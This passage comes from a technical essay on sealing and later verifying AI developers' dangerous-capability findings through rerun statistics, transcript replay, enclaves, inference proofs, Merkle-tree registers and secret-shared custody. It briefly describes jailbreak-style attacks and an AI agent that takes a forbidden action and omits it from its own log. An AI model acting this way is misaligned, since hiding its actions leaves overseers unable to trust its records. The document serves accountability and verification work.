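- About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, and 1.96 × 6.8 ≈ 13.4.

So two runs should usually differ by no more than about 13, and any result from 24 to 50 is consistent with the record. The evaluator's 29 is within that range, but a result of 15 would need an explanation.

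This check is loose, because a model with a true success rate of only 25% would still score between 24 and 50 on a rerun about six times in ten. Making more attempts in the original test would tighten it. If both runs had 1,000 attempts and the first had 370 successes, the two should usually differ by no more than about 42 successes, or 4 percentage points. Making more attempts only in the rerun helps much less. Even an endless rerun would leave a margin of about 9 points either side, because the original 100 attempts were a small sample.

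The calculation also assumes that every attempt was equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that the developer used 100 different tasks and the model always solves 30 of them, never solves 60, and solves each of the other ten 70% of the time. The expected score is still 37, but two runs should now differ by only about 4, and a rerun score of 31 would be suspicious. An evaluator can apply this narrower test only if the record lists the outcome of every task and the developer ran each task several times. Attempts that share a cause of failure, such as a tool that broke for an afternoon, widen the range.

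If a rerun falls outside the range, the evaluator has to rule out innocent causes before accusing anyone. The manifest shows whether the files are the same. Regrading the old transcripts shows whether the grader has changed, and comparing them with the new ones may show that a tool now behaves differently.

A successful rerun confirms that the model has the capability, even if someone forged the original transcripts. Most readers care mainly about this. The transcripts matter more when the dispute is about what the developer knew, such as whether its staff had seen the model do something specific before releasing it.

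### Matching a transcript to a model

Giving a model the same prompt again usually produces different text, so it is hard to check a transcript this way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. Fixing the seed repeats the random draws, and setting the temperature to zero removes them, since the model then always takes the most likely token. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can still give different answers at temperature zero.

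Model outputs vary because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the server is handling together. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company's conclusion that outputs vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

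Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times through a large model at temperature zero, produced 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such differences can change a reasoning model's line of thought and its accuracy. Batch size and the number and type of chips all had an effect, so they belong in the record of the setup.

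#### Exact and approximate replay

A developer can remove the variation with software that gives the same result for any batch size. *CoRun* (2026) found that such software made three common operations between 2.12 and 5.61 times slower, and proposed a scheduling method that avoids much of the slowdown. *EigenAI* (2026) tested a system built to be repeatable, and all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly. An older type of chip gave slightly different numbers.

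*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that ordinary software on NVIDIA chips already produces outputs that can be reproduced bit for bit, if the checker knows the type of chip, the exact weights in the format used, how the developer divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one number per step. The outputs of some heavily quantised models could not be reproduced exactly, because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

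Cankaya also reproduced the chips' rounding for a small model by emulating it on an ordinary processor. This could matter for a record that stays sealed for a decade, because the original chips may be hard to find by then. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type.

If the developer did not log all five, a checker can accept small differences instead. Karvonen and colleagues run the whole transcript through the committed model and compute which token it would have picked at each position with the same seed. Over 98% of tokens match when the developer is honest. The check detects a 4-bit quantised copy within 300 tokens and a wrong seed within about 500. Processing a finished transcript is also faster than generating a new one, because the model can process all its tokens at once.

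This method needs the weights, the full prompts, the seed and the developer's sampling procedure. The public has none of these for a closed model, but an evaluator could receive all of them when a commitment is opened.

A developer that chooses its own seeds can keep trying new ones until the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would produce 37 successes in about 740 tries, and all 37 transcripts would pass the replay. The developer could avoid suspicion of this by committing to the setup before an outside party publishes a random number, then deriving the seeds from that number.

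A checker can replay a sample of the records instead of all of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the party under inspection first commit to all its records, and that inspectors then rerun a random sample. If 10 of 100 transcripts were forged, a random sample of 20 would include at least one forgery about 90% of the time. The commitment has to come before the sample is chosen, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could forge the rest.

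Replay can miss forged tool outputs in tests where the model uses tools. The transcript includes these outputs, and the replay takes them as given. If someone inserted a line in which a server grants the model access, the model's response to that line might still be genuine and pass the replay. To detect the forgery, a checker has to rerun the tools too.

#### Trusted hardware

A developer can also collect evidence while the test runs. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that encrypts its memory and signs a hash of the software it runs with a key the manufacturer built in. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes loading the model, the test and the audit code into such an enclave and publishing the signed results in a public registry.

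Trask and colleagues did something similar with a commercial model, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts inside an enclave so that the evaluators did not see the weights and Google did not see the prompts. Before sending anything in, each side checked the signed hash against software it could rebuild from public code. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead below 5%.

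The enclave in this pilot released summary scores. For a commit-and-reveal protocol, it would also need to release a signed hash of the transcripts along with the hash of the weights, which would link the transcripts to those weights at the time of the test. The method seems best suited to question-and-answer tests. A hacking test in which the model moves through a network would require either putting the whole network inside the enclave or giving the enclave a carefully restricted connection to the network.

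Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume it was not colluding with the cloud provider. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this only moves the trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the approach does not extend to some chips that AI companies use, such as Google's TPUs. Even so, readers would need much less trust than they would with a bare transcript.

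#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference would remove the need to trust hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove, without revealing the weights, that a response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

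FlashProve is not yet suited to long evaluations. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, that its default proof checks a single token, and that it does not check random sampling. Solberg's system, Sable, covers a whole reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the sampling. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters costs about 6.4 cents, so proofs for 100 attempts of that length would cost $6.40. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

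Both systems also prove statements about a stand-in that uses whole-number arithmetic in place of the original model. In Solberg's tests on one model, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A developer could not use such a proof to vouch for transcripts it had already produced with the original model. It would have to run the whole test on the stand-in.

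Song's system checks the ordinary model instead, by testing random pieces of the computation. Its default settings, though, would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be acceptable for a customer checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for a hacking transcript in which success may depend on one command. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth is possible, but the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

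For now, the most practical course is to log Cankaya's five items and the seeds during the test, then let an evaluator replay a random sample when the commitment is opened. An enclave is worth the extra work when the developer expects a dispute and the test can run inside one.

### Attack techniques

An attack is often easier to check than a capability. The checker runs the sealed file against the target and sees whether it works. A program is very unlikely to take control of a computer by luck, so one success can be enough. Some attacks work only part of the time, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in a third of attempts, and for these the checker needs the same calculation as for a capability test. Some attacks on ciphers are faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run on any computer, so the checker has to verify the mathematics instead.

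An attack that gets past a model's safeguards may stop working when the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and a failed attempt on the new version doesn't show whether the attack worked on the old one. Open-source projects keep their old versions, but nobody outside the company keeps old versions of a hosted AI model. For anyone to verify the attack later, the developer would have to preserve the old weights together with the filters and hidden instructions used with them, or let an evaluator try the attack before the fix and sign a dated report.

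A capability result can be checked for longer because the committed weights do not change. If the setup still works, a rerun after ten years is as informative as one after ten days. A mathematical weakness does not expire either, since the method that broke an algorithm will still break it after users have moved to a different one.

Opening a commitment to an attack does not show whether the developer discovered the attack, bought it or received it from an outside researcher. It also does not show whether criminals could have found and used the attack themselves.

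The attack is usually the most dangerous part of the record, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. The developer should hash it separately, as Anthropic does with its exploits, and let an evaluator test it privately.

### A model list of fields

The list below works for both capability results and attacks. The developer should write "null" in any field that does not apply or whose answer it does not know, as Anthropic does.

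| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Record | Identifier, version of the field list, time of creation, nonce |
| Claim | The finding in one or two sentences that a later reader could test |
| Dates | When the developer made the finding, and when each test began and ended |
| Model | Name, checkpoint, number format, hash of the manifest |
| Preservation | How long the developer will keep the weights and the test files |
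| Safeguards | Filters, hidden instructions and other protections, with their versions |
| Tasks | Number of tasks, hash of the prompts and task files |
| Tools | Software and network that the model could use, with hashes of saved copies |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings, the seeds and how the developer chose them |
| Compute budget | Tries per task, and limits on tokens and time |
| Success criterion | The exact rule, and the date when the developer fixed it |
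| Grader | Person or model, instructions, version |
| Results | Attempts, successes and the outcome of each attempt |
| Transcripts | Hash of each transcript and of the grader's reasons |
| Computing log | Type of chip, division of work among chips, software versions, batch sizes |
| Attack | Hash of the file, the exact target version, how often it worked |
| Severity | Rating, scale and version, reasons, who decided and who disagreed |

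Each hash inside the record needs its own nonce, because the developer may later open the list while some of the files stay sealed.

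## Covering every test, including those that found nothing

A register is complete if it covers every finding within its scope, not only those the developer chose to enter. For a programme of hazard tests, a complete register has to include the tests that found nothing.

Suppose a developer seals the results of 64 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It has about a 96% chance of getting at least one alarm, which it can later reveal as proof of foresight. If it would rather look safe, it can reveal only the clean results. AI companies already select results like this for public rankings. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) recounts that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 private variants raised the best score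 by about 50 points, for models that averaged 1,200. Outsiders can't correct for this because they don't know how many variants a company tried or how alike they were. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

Scientific journals have a similar problem with negative results, and some now accept a study before the researchers run it, based only on its question and methods. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 such studies were negative, compared with 4% in 152 other articles from the same journals. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for this format, which would explain part of the gap but probably not all of it.

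A tamper-proof log does not show that a developer recorded every test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains over a party's own entries cannot show that the party left nothing out. The proof compares two histories. In one, an AI agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and does not log it. The log is identical in both cases and every signature is valid, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which history happened. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none and a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly states that completeness is not one of its goals.

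A register therefore needs either a second record that someone else keeps or a scope that the developer sets before it knows the results, so that any omission is visible. Preferably it has both.

### The escrow for a nuclear declaration

Philippe and colleagues worked out the fullest design with a fixed scope in 2019, for talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete list of sites at the outset. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the United States could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposed escrow, North Korea would hand over a single hash that committed it to the whole list, then reveal the list site by site as the talks progressed. The idea grew out of *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017).

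The hash is the root of a Merkle tree. North Korea hashes each entry, called a leaf, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any leaf changes the root. To open a leaf, North Korea reveals its content and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The inspectors then recompute the hashes from that leaf up to the root, without seeing the content of the other leaves.

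Philippe and colleagues give the tree a leaf for every place where a site could be, because North Korea could omit a site if the tree held only those it chose to list. Their grid covers the country from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with one point for each minute of latitude and longitude. This gives (6 × 60) × (7 × 60) = 151,200 points, about a mile apart. A point's two grid numbers, written in binary and joined, form an 18-bit key. Each bit of the key selects the left or right branch on the way down from the root, so every point has exactly one leaf, in a position that everyone can work out.

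Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare, so in more than 99.8% of the leaves it would commit to having nothing at that location. These empty leaves make it risky to hide a site, because North Korea has to open the leaf for any location the United States challenges. If the leaf is empty and inspectors then find weapons there, they also have North Korea's binding statement that there were none. With an ordinary sealed list, North Korea could prove that a site was not on it only by opening the entire list.

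A challenge works only if the United States already has some reason to suspect a place. If North Korea hid ten sites, inspectors visiting 100 random grid points would have less than a 1% chance of finding one, so the design relies on satellites and other intelligence to narrow the search. Inspectors could also visit a random selection of the declared sites, which would raise confidence in the rest of the list. But Philippe and colleagues think North Korea may prefer to start with sites that are already known.

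Each leaf has several levels of detail. The outer message holds the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner message. The inner message, which needs its own nonce, holds the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer message early to prove that it had declared the site, and keep the inner one sealed until just before an inspection.

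The outer message also includes North Korea's nonce and the inspectors' random number, which prevents North Korea from using a root prepared a year earlier, before it moved its weapons. But the random number shows only that the hashing was recent. North Korea could still copy last year's inventory into a new message, and only an inspection would reveal that.

### A table of models and tests

An AI developer could replace the map with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each hazard test. The developer would fix the rows and columns before testing began, and later commit to an entry for every cell.

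Some of the models will not exist when the developer fixes the table, so the table needs a rule for which models count. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that this is practical. Its researchers registered their tests on 25 March 2026, along with a rule covering mid-tier conversational models from four companies that were released after that date and listed on a particular marketplace. Six models qualified. A hazard register would need a broader rule, because a developer may find the most dangerous results in models it never releases. The rule could cover, for example, every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, including versions without safeguards.

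The developer should also set its criteria for a dangerous result before testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers report which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that cannot publish its criteria can publish a hash of them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists hashes of non-public preregistrations among the items an evaluation report should note.

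Each cell should show whether the developer completed the test, stopped it early or never ran it, since an empty cell could mean any of these. For a null result, the cell should also show how hard the developer looked. If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all 100, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The cell can include the hash of a full record of the prompts, tools and transcripts.

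The cell should also include trial runs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that experiments with AI agents are cheap enough for researchers to try many versions that readers never hear about, and its template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and which models they tried first. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is fine, but a hazard test is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer chose the prompt because the model did badly on it.

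### Opening one cell of 64

For example, a table might have eight models and eight tests, each numbered from 0 to 7. Three binary digits identify the model and three more identify the test. Model 5 is 101 and test 2 is 010, so the cell where they meet has the key 101010. The developer hashes each of the 64 cells with a separate nonce, then hashes those hashes in pairs to get 32, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally the root, which it publishes with an outside timestamp.

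A year later, the developer opens the cell for model 5 and test 2. It reveals the content, the nonce and six other hashes:

| Hash that the developer supplies | Cells it covers |
|---|---|
| Model 5, test 3 | 1 |
| Model 5, tests 0 and 1 | 2 |
| Model 5, tests 4 to 7 | 4 |
| Model 4, all tests | 8 |
| Models 6 and 7, all tests | 16 |
| Models 0 to 3, all tests | 32 |

Together, the six hashes cover the other 63 cells. The checker hashes the opened cell, hashes the result together with the first hash in the table, then does the same with each of the others in turn. The seventh hash should match the published root. The key determines which hash goes on the left at each step, so the developer can't pass off another cell's result as this one's. Opening one cell in a table of a million would take only 20 other hashes.

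*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs that use the same kind of tree to record the certificates that identify websites. The logs add one fixed byte before hashing each leaf and a different one before hashing each pair, which prevents anyone from presenting a hash from the middle of the tree as a leaf. A hazard register should add these bytes too.

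The six hashes reveal nothing about the results in the other cells, as long as every cell has its own secret nonce. Null results would otherwise be especially easy to guess. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry (2025) avoids storing thousands of nonces by deriving them all from one secret key, in a way that revealing one does not expose the others.

Readers may still be able to infer things that an opened record doesn't state. In Perry's system, a country that opens a warhead's maintenance record may also reveal where the warhead was beforehand, because the treaty's rules limit what can change between one record and the next. Similarly, if an opened record shows that model 5 broke into a test network in 90 of 100 attempts, readers can roughly estimate how its more capable successor did.

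The order of the digits affects how many other hashes a developer needs to supply to open several cells together. If the model's digits come first, opening all eight results for one model takes three other hashes, while opening one test's results for all eight models takes 24. A developer that expected questions about particular tests might put the test's digits first.

The developer could still put false results in some cells. As with transcripts, an evaluator can look for them by checking a random sample chosen after the commitment. If four of the 64 results were false, a random sample of 16 would include at least one about 69% of the time, though the evaluator might have to rerun that test to recognise that the result was false. Random checks are much more useful here than on the map of North Korea because the table is small.

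### Tests that are on no list

The comparison with North Korea is imperfect because a developer can run an unlisted test on an unlisted model and leave no place to inspect. Land is fixed, so every site has to be somewhere on the grid, where inspectors can go and look. A developer also may not know what to list. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects it to be difficult to list every worrying capability in advance. A hazard may also emerge outside any test, for example if a model finds a weakness in a cipher while working on ordinary mathematics.

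A catch-all column would narrow this gap. For each model, the developer would commit to a list of all its other hazard findings, or to a statement that it had none. If the developer hid a finding, one authentic document could later prove that its commitment was false. Without the column, the developer could reply that the finding was outside the register's scope. Zhao similarly writes that one authenticated exception can contradict a claim about everything an agent did, but that confirming the claim requires independent records that would have shown any exception.

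#### Numbers and chains

The evaluation software could give each run a number when it starts, before anyone knows the result. If the register then jumped from run 316 to run 318, readers would know to ask about run 317. The developer should also have to give a reason for withdrawing an entry, which Anthropic's ledger does not require before an opening. Numbering would make it harder to drop a run after seeing the result, but it would not cover tests that staff run with other software.

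Chained commitments protect the register's history from later changes. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state making regular declarations should sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous signed one. A developer that published a root this way every quarter could not replace the spring table after an accident in the summer. It should publish a root even for a quarter with no tests, so that readers don't mistake the lack of tests for a failure to report.

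Laurie and colleagues use Merkle trees to show that a growing log still contains all its earlier entries in the same order. If a log grows from 64 entries to 128, the proof is a single hash, which covers the new half. But a dishonest operator can show different versions of the log to different readers, so readers need to compare the roots they receive.

In Perry's system, a country makes a new commitment every time it moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, and links it to the warhead's previous commitment. The country also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new record obeys the treaty's rules without revealing the record. Each proof takes about 33 minutes to make and under 25 milliseconds to check. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. An AI developer could keep a similar chain of commitments for each model and add to it whenever someone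 tested the model. The developer would then have less time to drop an awkward result than it would with a quarterly table. A proof might also show that every cell contained a properly completed entry, but not that the entry was true.

#### Records that someone else keeps

Zhao's remedy for omissions is a second record, written by someone the audited party doesn't control, which an auditor compares with the first in both directions. For hazard tests, this could be a cloud provider's log of the jobs that ran on its chips. The auditor would check that every job labelled as a hazard test has an entry in the developer's table and that every entry has a matching job. Labelling the jobs is difficult because a hazard test consists of prompts and responses, like most other uses of a model, and the cloud provider may see only how many chips the developer used and for how long.

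The developer's own evaluation logs are also useful if its staff rely on them. Perry argues that the United States and Russia keep their warhead databases accurate because an error could lead to the loss or theft of a weapon, and that maintaining a second, false set would be burdensome. An AI developer likewise needs accurate test results to decide what safeguards a model requires. Keeping false logs would therefore be burdensome too, but probably less so than keeping false warhead records, since a small team could keep one sensitive result in a separate file.

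Accounting for the developer's computing power would not reliably expose a hidden test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how the operator of a data centre could show that it had too little unexplained chip time left for a forbidden training run. Hazard tests need much less chip time. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and accounts for 99% of their time over 90 days. The remaining 1% is 216,000 chip-hours. A test with 100 attempts, each using eight chips for eight hours, takes 6,400 chip-hours, so the developer could hide 33 such tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead describes using accounting to limit the computing power available for faking records.

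Tamper-proof hardware could one day log everything that enters or leaves a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes such a device but says it could take several years to develop. Even then, if a model searched a program for flaws, the device could not determine whether the model's user meant to repair or exploit them.

#### Making unlisted tests less useful

Laurie and colleagues expect that web browsers will eventually refuse any certificate missing from the public logs, which would push issuers to log them all. Regulators and customers could similarly ignore any safety claim based on a test that was not numbered before it ran. A developer would then gain nothing from running ten unlisted tests and citing the best one. But this rule would not affect a developer that ran an unlisted test, found a hazard and kept quiet, because it would not want to cite the result.

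For that case, the most promising check comes from people who know about the test, such as the staff who ran it and any resident evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who warned that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This suggests that some insiders will speak out, but outsiders can't check a register against a general warning.

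Signed receipts would make such reports easier to check. The logs that Laurie and colleagues describe return a signed timestamp for each certificate submitted. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log has misbehaved. Evaluation software could likewise give an engineer a signed receipt with the run number, the model and the time at the start of each hazard test. If the developer left that run out of its table, the engineer could prove the omission to the registrar without revealing what the test found. Staff who tested a model outside the system would have no receipt, but they could still report that the developer's catch-all entry was false.

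## Who holds the right to open the record

An engineer's receipt can prove that the register lacks a record, but nobody outside the company learns what a registered record contains until someone opens it. The opening right is the power to open a sealed record or to order someone else to open it. It is easy to confuse with four other powers, and a protocol can give each of them to a different party:

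- **Holding the file.** A cloud company can store an encrypted record for years without being able to read it.
- **Reading it.** An evaluator may read a record in private to check it against the commitment, yet have no say over who sees it next.
- **Ordering its release.** Nobody can take back a public release, so a body that can order an opening to one evaluator need not have the power to order a release to everyone.
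- **Publishing it.** Anyone who can decrypt the record is able to publish it, whether or not a contract allows this.

With a bare hash, the developer holds the only copy of the record and the nonce, chooses who reads them, and decides whether to publish. A court could order the developer to open the record, but the developer would still have to comply. Anthropic's ledger has the same weakness, since readers could count its overdue entries but not open them.

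### Four arrangements

A developer can give up some of this control by depositing a copy of the sealed record, normally encrypted, with someone else. Anyone who holds a deposit, or a share of the key to it, is a custodian. The deposit has to include every nonce, because without them a custodian could read the record but could not prove that it was the one the developer had committed to.

| Who can open the record | Refusal | Leaks | Loss | Coercion |
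|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer can refuse | No extra copy to steal | The record is gone if the developer loses it or deletes it | Pressure on one company is enough |
| One outside custodian | The developer cannot block an opening, but the custodian can | One more readable copy | The record survives if either party keeps its copy | Pressure on the custodian can force or prevent an opening |
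| Developer and custodian jointly | Either can block the use of the deposit | A thief needs both keys | The deposit is useless if either key is lost | Forcing it open takes pressure on both, blocking it on one |
| Any three of five custodians | Three must refuse | A thief needs three shares | The deposit survives the loss of two shares | Forcing or blocking takes pressure on three |

A government might force a custodian to open a record or forbid it from opening one. The developer keeps its own copy in every arrangement, so a thief can always try to steal the record from the developer instead of the custodian.

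Joint control does little to prevent the developer from refusing to open the record. The developer can open its own copy without any help, so the second key only gives it a veto over the custodian. The main benefit is that a thief who robs the custodian gets nothing readable.

### IBBIS as a single custodian

The closest working example of an outside custodian comes from biology. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein design tools could rework dangerous proteins to get past the software that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. The researchers spent months working confidentially with those companies and others to improve the software. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). The researchers withheld some of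 the data and code and placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how IBBIS shares this material. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Before receiving the material, approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms that bar them from publishing it.

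Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025) that the authors had sorted the material into three tiers by how much it might help someone who wanted to do harm. The first holds the redesigned sequences, the second adds whether the screening software caught them, and the third is the code. She expected most applicants to qualify. They need to belong to a recognisable institution, or have a good explanation for why they don't, and give a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply.

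If IBBIS cannot continue, the material passes to another trusted organisation, though Microsoft does not name one or explain who would choose it. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the storage and the access programme permanently. An endowment protects a custodian better than an annual fee, which a developer could stop paying if it disliked one of the custodian's decisions. IBBIS may declassify material once the risks subside.

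This model would need some changes to work for a register of hazard findings. Alexanian works at IBBIS and is also an author of the paper, but a custodian that may have to open a record against the developer's wishes should have no stake in the finding. Applicants to IBBIS also want the data mainly for their own research. Microsoft describes no public hash of the withheld files, so a scientist who receives them has to trust that nobody has altered them since publication, though a hash would be easy to add.

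The arrangement took a long time to set up. Bruce Wittmann recalled in the podcast that the main screening platforms had a fix within a week or two and that the team had written the paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to release and how. Reviewers at *Science* had asked for some of the withheld details, and the final paper included much that the team had left out of its December 2024 preprint. The team has since used IBBIS again, for the withheld data behind Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues' *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026).

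Custodians also need money and staff. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, drew on interviews with organisations that restrict access to biological data and tools or are considering it. The smaller ones cited hosting costs and legal fees, and one expected to spend staff time verifying each user. US national laboratories were confident they already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures. But some interviewees warned that people in other countries might find a platform run by the US government difficult to use, and any public body acting as custodian could have the same problem.

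### Splitting the key

If opening the record requires several custodians but not all of them, no single custodian can leak it or block its opening. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that it can be recovered from any k of them. Anyone with only k − 1 pieces learns nothing, because every possible secret remains equally likely. The paper recommends the method for managing encryption keys. The developer therefore encrypts the whole record once, gives each custodian a copy of the encrypted file, and splits only the key.

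The method relies on two points determining a line and three determining a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 9 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The developer draws two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and writes f(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x². The key is f(0).
2. It works out one share for each custodian, from f(1) to f(5). For the fifth, 9 + 20 + 50 = 79, which leaves a remainder of 10. The five shares are 15, 2, 16, 11 and 10.
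3. It sends each custodian one share in private and deletes its working.
4. To recover the key, three custodians find the parabola through their points and read off its value at zero. For the first three custodians, the standard formula reduces to 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 6 + 16 = 55, which leaves 9.

Other groups of three need different multipliers but give the same answer. For the last three, 10f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) = 160 − 165 + 60 = 55.

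Together, the first two custodians can work out only that the key is 39 + f(3). Since f(3) could be any number from 0 to 22, and each gives a different key, they cannot rule out any key. In practice the key would be 256 bits long, and the arithmetic would replace 23 with a prime slightly larger than the largest possible key. Each share would then be about as long as the key, however large the record.

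The mathematics enforces only the number of custodians. Any three can open the record on a whim, and any three can keep it shut, so they need a contract that fixes the dates or events that require an opening. (A developer could also arrange for a record to open automatically after a set time, without custodians.)

Whoever combines three shares has the key permanently. The custodians can send their shares directly to the evaluator who will check the record, so that no custodian reads it. Each record needs its own key, because with a shared key, opening one record would expose all the others.

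### Checking the shares

Shamir's scheme does not protect custodians from a developer that hands out bad shares. If the second custodian had received 3 instead of 2, the first three would compute 45 − 9 + 16 = 52 and get a key of 6. The record would not decrypt, and the custodians would not know which share was wrong or whether the developer or a custodian was to blame.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each custodian check its share on the day it arrives. In a scheme that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the developer publishes a check value for each number in its formula. Using powers of 2 modulo 47, the check values for 9, 4 and 2 are:

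- 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 42
- 2⁴ = 16
- 2² = 4

The second custodian, whose share is 2, computes 2² = 4. It then combines the published values as 42 × 16² × 4⁴, which also equals 4 modulo 47, so the share is valid. A false share of 3 would have given 2³ = 8.

The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. The exponents here add up to 9 + (4 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 25, which is f(2) before taking the remainder, so the combined value is 2²⁵. Powers of 2 modulo 47 repeat every 23 steps, so 2²⁵ and 2² leave the same remainder.

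Anyone could work back from 42 to 9 by trying all 23 possibilities. The real scheme uses numbers so large that no known method can do this on an ordinary computer. But the check values still determine the key, so a large quantum computer or a new mathematical attack could expose it. A variant that Torben Pedersen published in 1991 is safer for a record that may stay sealed for decades, because its check values reveal nothing about the key even to someone with unlimited computing power.

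### Checking the deposit

Five good shares could still belong to the key of a worthless file. A developer that wanted the credit for making a deposit without the risk could encrypt random noise and split the key honestly. Custodians therefore need evidence that the encrypted file contains the record and nonce behind the public commitment. There are at least three ways to get it:

- **An evaluator checks.** Someone who has already read the finding computes the hash, encrypts the record and signs a statement that the two match. This is the cheapest method, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator.
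- **A secure enclave checks.** Software inside the protected part of a chip takes in the record and the nonce, then produces the encrypted file and a signed statement that the hash is correct. No person has to read the record, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **The developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof.** The proof shows that the shared key decrypts the file to something with the published hash, without revealing what it is. Perry's proofs about warhead records suggest that this could be practical for a short record. It would be much more expensive for gigabytes of transcripts.

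If nobody checks a deposit, the custodians won't discover that it is false until they try to open it. They can still prove who was responsible if the developer signed the encrypted file when depositing it. Without that signature, the developer could accuse the custodians of damaging the file.

### How often three of five fails

Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance of leaking its share and a 10% chance of being unavailable when someone needs it, whether because it has closed, lost its share or refused to help. If the custodians fail independently of one another, the chances are:

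| Number of custodians that fail | Leaked | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² ≈ 0.0000768 | 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081 |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 0.0000008 | 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045 |
| All five | 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.000000003 | 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 |
| Total | about 0.008% | about 0.9% |

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three custodians out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The key is exposed if three custodians leak their shares, and it can't be recovered if three are absent, because the two remaining shares are one too few.

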